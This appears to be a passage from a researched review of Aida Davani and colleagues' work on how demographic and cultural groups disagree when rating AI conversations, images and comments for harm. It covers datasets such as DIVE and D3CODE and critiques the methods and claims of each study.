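A score of 1 means members agree with one another about as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher score suggests a shared perspective, and a score below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than among themselves. To check whether a score could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and counted how often random groups produced an equally extreme score.

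They applied the index to 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated for safety by the same 104 people in the United States. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own, but differences appeared when race and gender were combined, which a developer who balanced the raters by gender alone would miss. White men had the highest score, 1.26 (0.218 / 0.173), largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women had the lowest, 0.54.

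But the groups were very small, with nine White men and nine Asian women. Of the high scores, only the White men's remained significant after a correction for testing many groups at once. The index can also be high when a group's members agree very little. In the cross-cultural data behind D3CODE, raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries scored 2.2 even though their agreement with one another was only 0.137, because their agreement with everyone else was lower still, at 0.061. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that their method cannot yet separate disagreement worth preserving from disagreement caused by problems such as poor training.

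### DIVE and pluralistic alignment

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to AI image generators. Davani and 12 co-authors call for "pluralistic alignment", which means building AI that accounts for diverse and conflicting human values instead of a single average. They also want people to be able to steer a model towards different values.

Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model produced from it. The 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, covering every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, scoring how harmful they found each pair and, separately, how harmful they thought others would find it.

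Women tended to see more harm than men, and Black raters more than White raters, but the differences were modest. If one woman and one man rated an image, the chance that the woman gave the higher score for harm to herself was 55%, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for a Black and a White rater, and 50.3% for the youngest and oldest generations. All three gaps narrowed when raters estimated the harm to others. Groups that combined traits, such as age and race, were sometimes more distinctive. The GRASP index was 1.04 for the youngest generation as a whole but 1.39 for its Black members.

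The researchers simulated panels of five raters to see whether such differences could change a safety decision. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels would each probably flag 24 to 28 images for bias that a panel of raters from outside that group would pass. That is about 5–6% of the 450 pairs in the bias category. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because they chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed.

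Those earlier raters, who were trained in safety policy, also missed many of the bias cases that DIVE's raters considered harmful. So did two automated safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. Calling these cases "missed" assumes that DIVE's raters were right. The policy-trained raters and both classifiers did better on sexually explicit images. The researchers had no demographic information about the policy-trained raters, so they couldn't tell whether the differences came from training or background.

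The team then asked a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate the images as a member of each group would. The correlation with that group's ratings rose from 0.02 without demographic details to 0.23 with them, which is still low. The team didn't try giving Gemma the wrong group's details, so the improvement doesn't prove that Gemma's ratings reflected real differences between the groups. A follow-up could check this with mismatched details, much as Orlikowski and colleagues used random groups in their 2023 study. Rastogi and colleagues describe demographics as a stand-in for lived experience, and they suggest testing whether people's own values also predict what they consider harmful.

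## What has the work at Google found about culture?

People in different regions of the world differ, on average, in how offensive they find the same English comment, but Davani and colleagues at Google found that individuals differ far more than regions do. The evidence for this finding is considerably stronger than the evidence in Davani's later work on how language models describe national cultures.

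### The D3CODE dataset

D3CODE contains 4,554 English comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions: Arab Culture, the Indian Cultural Sphere, Latin America, North America, Oceania, the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Each region had between 516 and 554 participants.

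Davani, Díaz, Baker and Prabhakaran published two papers on these ratings in 2024. *D3CODE* presents the dataset, and *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) looks for the reasons for the differences. Both papers use the same participants, so their results don't confirm each other independently. The dataset's repository, *D3code*, covers both papers. An early version of the study, *Disentangling Disagreements on Offensiveness* (Davani, Diaz and colleagues, 2023), appeared at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms.

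The comments came from two public collections by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online safety. Half were likely to cause disagreement, judging by the scores of Jigsaw's annotators. Another 40% mentioned a gender, religion or sexual orientation, and the last 10% expressed a moral sentiment. The researchers found that last group using a program trained on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Davani had helped create at USC.

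Each participant rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The researchers mixed in five plainly harmless comments as a check and removed anyone who failed it. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own understanding. Each comment received at least 24 ratings, including at least three from every region.

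Participants then answered a moral foundations questionnaire with 36 statements. It scores each person from 1 to 5 on care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination). Atari and Dehghani, Davani's colleagues from USC, had helped develop this version and test it in many cultures.

### How the regions differed

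Participants from Arab Culture gave the highest average rating, 1.19, followed by those from Latin America, at 1.13. Participants from the Sinosphere and Oceania gave the lowest, at 0.80. The averages imply a scale from 0 to 4, so the largest gap between regions is about a tenth of the scale. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when the researchers allowed for age, gender and socio-economic status one at a time.

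Countries varied more than regions. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaged above 1.2, while China averaged below 0.6. Davani and colleagues suspect that China's low figure may partly reflect an unusual group of participants, about two-thirds of whom were between 30 and 50. The regional differences held without the Chinese data. Participants from countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower ratings, but this trend became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded China.

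Giving participants a definition slightly reduced disagreement between regions. The F statistic, which compares differences between groups with variation inside them, was 15.22 for participants who saw the definition and 18.95 for those who didn't. A company that writes clearer instructions for its annotators should still expect some regional disagreement.

According to *D3CODE*, comments that named social groups divided the regions most. They scored 0.47 on the paper's measure of disagreement between regions, compared with 0.41 for randomly selected comments. The gap is modest, but the random comments were already likely to cause disagreement. The classifiers in Davani's doctoral research also made many of their mistakes on comments that named social groups.

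Agreement was low even within groups, whether the researchers grouped people by region or by similar moral profiles. A single "Latin American" or "high-care" label would therefore hide much of the same disagreement as a single global label. In the companion paper, Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region.

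### Do moral values explain the differences?

The companion paper uses a mediation analysis to test whether people in different regions rate comments differently partly because they hold different moral values. The researchers first showed that ratings differ by region, then that moral scores do too, and finally estimated how much of the regional difference in ratings each moral score accounts for.

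Regions differed on all six moral foundations, but only care and purity significantly mediated the regional differences in ratings. The estimated effect was about five times as large for care as for purity (0.034 and 0.007 in absolute value). In most regions, people who cared more about avoiding harm to others found the comments more offensive. The Sinosphere showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers attribute to the Chinese data.

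They then split each person's score into their country's average and the person's distance from it. People who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher, and those one point above on purity gave ratings 0.05 points higher. Both effects were statistically significant, but the effects of the country averages were not. Davani and colleagues conclude that individual values matter more than national ones.

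That conclusion is too strong. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, larger than the individual effect, and the two estimates for purity were equal. With only 21 countries, a national effect is hard to measure precisely, so a non-significant result doesn't mean the effect is small.

According to the paper's abstract, moral values play "a far more important role" than geography and culture. The 39.5% figure cannot support this, because it covers every source of difference between people's ratings, including temperament and a habit of choosing high or low numbers. Moral values explain only some of that difference. Participants also answered the moral questionnaire after rating 40 potentially offensive comments, which could have influenced their answers.

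The data support the more modest claim that concern for care and purity is associated with how offensive people find a comment, including among people from the same country. This is useful to know because most datasets record age and gender, if anything, and not values.

### Whose judgement does an existing tool match?

Davani and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's tool for detecting toxic comments. The tool's scores correlated most with the majority votes of participants from Latin America and Arab Culture, and least with those from the Sinosphere and Oceania. Its scores also agreed slightly more with the ratings of people who scored high on care.

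This could be because Perspective tends to give fairly high scores, as do participants from Latin America and Arab Culture, an explanation the researchers acknowledge. It doesn't necessarily mean that Latin American values shaped the tool. They also suggest that companies may have recruited many of the original annotators from the Global South, but the researchers had no data on those annotators to check this. Perspective measures toxicity, defined as language likely to drive people out of a discussion, which isn't quite the same as offensiveness.

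### The limits of an English-only study

All the comments were in English, and the researchers accepted only people who reported a high level of English. In countries such as Brazil or Japan, this favours people with particular kinds of schooling or work. A Brazilian may also react differently to an insult in English than to one in Portuguese, so some of the differences between regions could come from language. Davani and colleagues defend the design as realistic, because companies often collect labels for English text from people who speak other languages at home. They acknowledge that the participants may not represent their regions.

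The researchers wanted cultural variety, but having to recruit everyone through one platform also influenced which countries they chose. They found only 57 people in Qatar and 43 in South Korea. Some regional averages mostly reflect one country. Indians made up 80% of the Indian Cultural Sphere, and Canadians outnumbered Americans in North America by more than two to one.

The researchers do not claim that one culture's labels are more correct than another's. They say the moral scores are not a scale for comparing the morality of people or cultures.

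### Does culture matter in other datasets?

Saakyan and colleagues tested how far these findings hold elsewhere by reanalysing eight datasets, including D3CODE and the image dataset DIVE. They assigned raters to cultural zones on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on a worldwide survey of values. The map places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

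They began with a statistical model that allowed for differences in how strict raters were and how harmful items were. They then added the raters' demographics, and finally their cultural zones. Adding cultural zones improved the model even after demographics in six of the eight datasets, including D3CODE, but not in the other two, one of which was DIVE.

The table shows how much each addition reduced the unexplained differences between raters in three of the datasets. The last column gives the share of "culturally sensitive" items, which only one cultural group is likely to consider unsafe.

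| Dataset | Demographics alone | Cultural zone alone | Zone, after demographics | Culturally sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | none | 13.9% |

The result for DIVE is probably less of a contradiction than it seems. All its raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and Saakyan and colleagues preferred country of birth when assigning zones. Among people living in those countries, birthplace overlaps heavily with ethnicity, which the demographic model already included. D3CODE, by contrast, doesn't record ethnicity, so some of the effect that appears to come from culture could come from ethnicity.

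The reanalysis supports both parts of Davani's finding. Culture affects ratings, but it explains only about 5% of the differences between D3CODE's raters. In Davani's model, which groups the countries differently, country and region together account for about 8% of the variation between people (3.6 / 43.1).

Small average effects can still change decisions about particular comments. To find such cases, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by which side of each axis they fall on. For each item, they estimated the probability that most people in each group would call it unsafe. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if there was more than a 50% chance that one particular group would be the only one to do so. One example from D3CODE is a comment that calls something "disgusting" and asks how long the Roman Catholic Church will take to wise up. None of the eight raters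 from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, while all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

Of the 485 sensitive comments in D3CODE, 289 were judged unsafe only by people from countries with traditional, survival-oriented values. A company that recruited no annotators from those countries would probably label these comments safe.

The figure of roughly 10% depends heavily on how the researchers defined "unsafe". In D3CODE, any rating above "not offensive at all" counted as unsafe. Some groups had as few as three raters for an item, so chance probably produced some of the cases. When the researchers required a probability above 0.7 instead of 0.5, the share fell to about 3%. D3CODE's comments were also chosen partly to cause disagreement, and a sample of ordinary comments would probably include fewer sensitive ones. The 10% is a share of all the items, but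 the paper's conclusion describes it as the share of unsafe items that a company could miss.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace raters from different cultures. On D3CODE, the four models they tried did not consistently beat a rule that labelled everything unsafe. They had somewhat more success training a small model to find culturally sensitive comments. It had an F1 score of 0.72 on a test where about half the comments were sensitive, compared with about 0.67 for labelling every comment sensitive. The model could help decide which comments need a wider range of raters, but it would miss many sensitive ones.

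The reanalysis is not fully independent of Davani and colleagues. Aroyo, who worked with Davani on GRASP, is a co-author, and Davani and Prabhakaran are thanked in the acknowledgements. Saakyan did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind. But most of the eight datasets came from other researchers, so the evidence for the broader pattern is more convincing than a new analysis of D3CODE alone would be.

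### Collecting and describing stereotypes

Judgements about stereotypes also depend on where people live. Most earlier collections of stereotypes for testing language models focused on Western societies. For SeeGULL (2023), Davani, Dev and others used the language models PaLM and GPT-3 to generate candidate stereotypes. Raters from different parts of the world then judged whether these stereotypes existed in their societies. SeeGULL covers 179 identity groups, according to the abstract on Google Research's *Aida Davani* page.

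Raters also scored how offensive the stereotypes were, and people inside and outside a group's region judged the same stereotypes differently. The method produces many candidates with little effort, and raters can reject those that aren't real stereotypes. Because raters only review what the models generate, SeeGULL may still miss stereotypes that rarely appear in the models' training text.

A list of stereotypes is also little help in judging when they cause harm. In *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) break a stereotype into five components: the target group, the attribute associated with it, the characteristics of that association, the group that holds the belief, and the context. In the valley remark, the target group is valley people, the attribute is stupidity, and the group that holds the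 belief is outsiders. A test that recorded only the target group and the attribute would not distinguish a novel that quotes the remark from a chatbot that recommends rejecting a job applicant from the valley.

### Cultural Authenticity

*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues), of which Davani is joint first author, examines whether language models describe a country by what its own people consider important. It uses an existing survey that asked people which artifacts, practices or other attributes mattered most in their culture. The study covers Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea.

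The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the survey answers into 11 facets, including cuisine, sports, religious rituals and architecture. Each country's profile was the share of labels that each facet received. The researchers then prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe the same countries. Each model answered 85 prompts five times, giving 425 responses per country. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the facets mentioned in each response, then turned the counts into profiles to compare with the survey.

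For GPT-4o and Claude, the match was weaker for countries culturally further from the United States. Gemini showed no such trend. It had the best match in six countries and GPT-4o in the other three, while Claude consistently had the lowest scores. With only nine countries, one or two unusual results could produce or hide a trend.

All three models made nearly the same errors. To measure the errors, the researchers subtracted each survey profile from the model's profile. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.968 to 0.977. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a shared bias in how companies train language models.

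However, much of this correlation may come from the method. The models tended to mention many facets in each response, and the researchers counted each facet once per response, however briefly it appeared. Survey answers were often just a few words, such as "Berlin wall", and could cover only one or two facets. Architecture and physical spaces received 45% of the survey labels on average, far more than any other facet. If two models both spread their mentions evenly over 11 facets, each would give architecture about 9%, 36 percentage points below the survey figure. Their errors would then correlate strongly even if the models had learned from different texts. Asking the models for equally short answers would give a fairer comparison.

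The researchers also suggest that the models share a "tourist gaze", which favours exotic or easily consumed features over the social norms that matter to residents. The survey does not fit this well, because residents named architecture and physical spaces most often, while values, norms, beliefs and morality received less than 7% of the labels.

Gemini's coding of the data may also be incomplete. The team checked 258 of the coded survey answers, using Google Translate for languages they didn't know well, and found 97% of the labels correct. But this check would not catch missing labels. If Gemini overlooked references to food in Hindi, for example, the profile for India would be wrong even if every label it assigned was correct.

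A Gemini model also coded the responses of all three models, including its own. It may detect the facets more easily in text that resembles its own writing, which could contribute to Gemini's better results. All five authors work at Google, which makes Gemini. This doesn't prove that the comparison was unfair, but it would be more credible if people or another company's model had coded the responses.

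The comparison was also uneven, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small, inexpensive model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's leading model when it came out. All three models are now more than a year old, and their developers have released several newer ones, so the rankings are weak evidence about current models. Researchers could repeat the test on the newer models.

The 11 facets come from a broader proposal, *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), whose 19 authors include Davani. The paper divides cultural intelligence into recognising when a request depends on culture, working out which culture is relevant, and giving an accurate and suitably rich answer.

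### Views on AI safety and governance

In December 2023, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran presented the offensiveness study at a workshop on AI, moral philosophy and moral psychology at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in a paper titled *Cross-cultural differences in evaluating offensive language and the role of moral foundations*.

Davani's clearest statements on safety and governance since 2022 are in co-authored papers. In the companion paper to D3CODE, Davani and colleagues ask whose values AI models should follow. They suggest that aligning models with people's moral concerns could work better than focusing mainly on demographics. They want more varied groups of annotators and a greater role for culture in deciding what counts as harm, but they don't recommend recruiting annotators to fill quotas for moral values.

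Davani and colleagues also recognise that following a society's norms can hurt marginalised people within it. Localising the labels could therefore repeat the problem with majority voting inside each country. For example, an insult to gay people could get through because most local annotators accept it. They call for working directly with affected communities and for international regulation to protect vulnerable people's human rights, but they don't say who should decide when local norms conflict with those rights.
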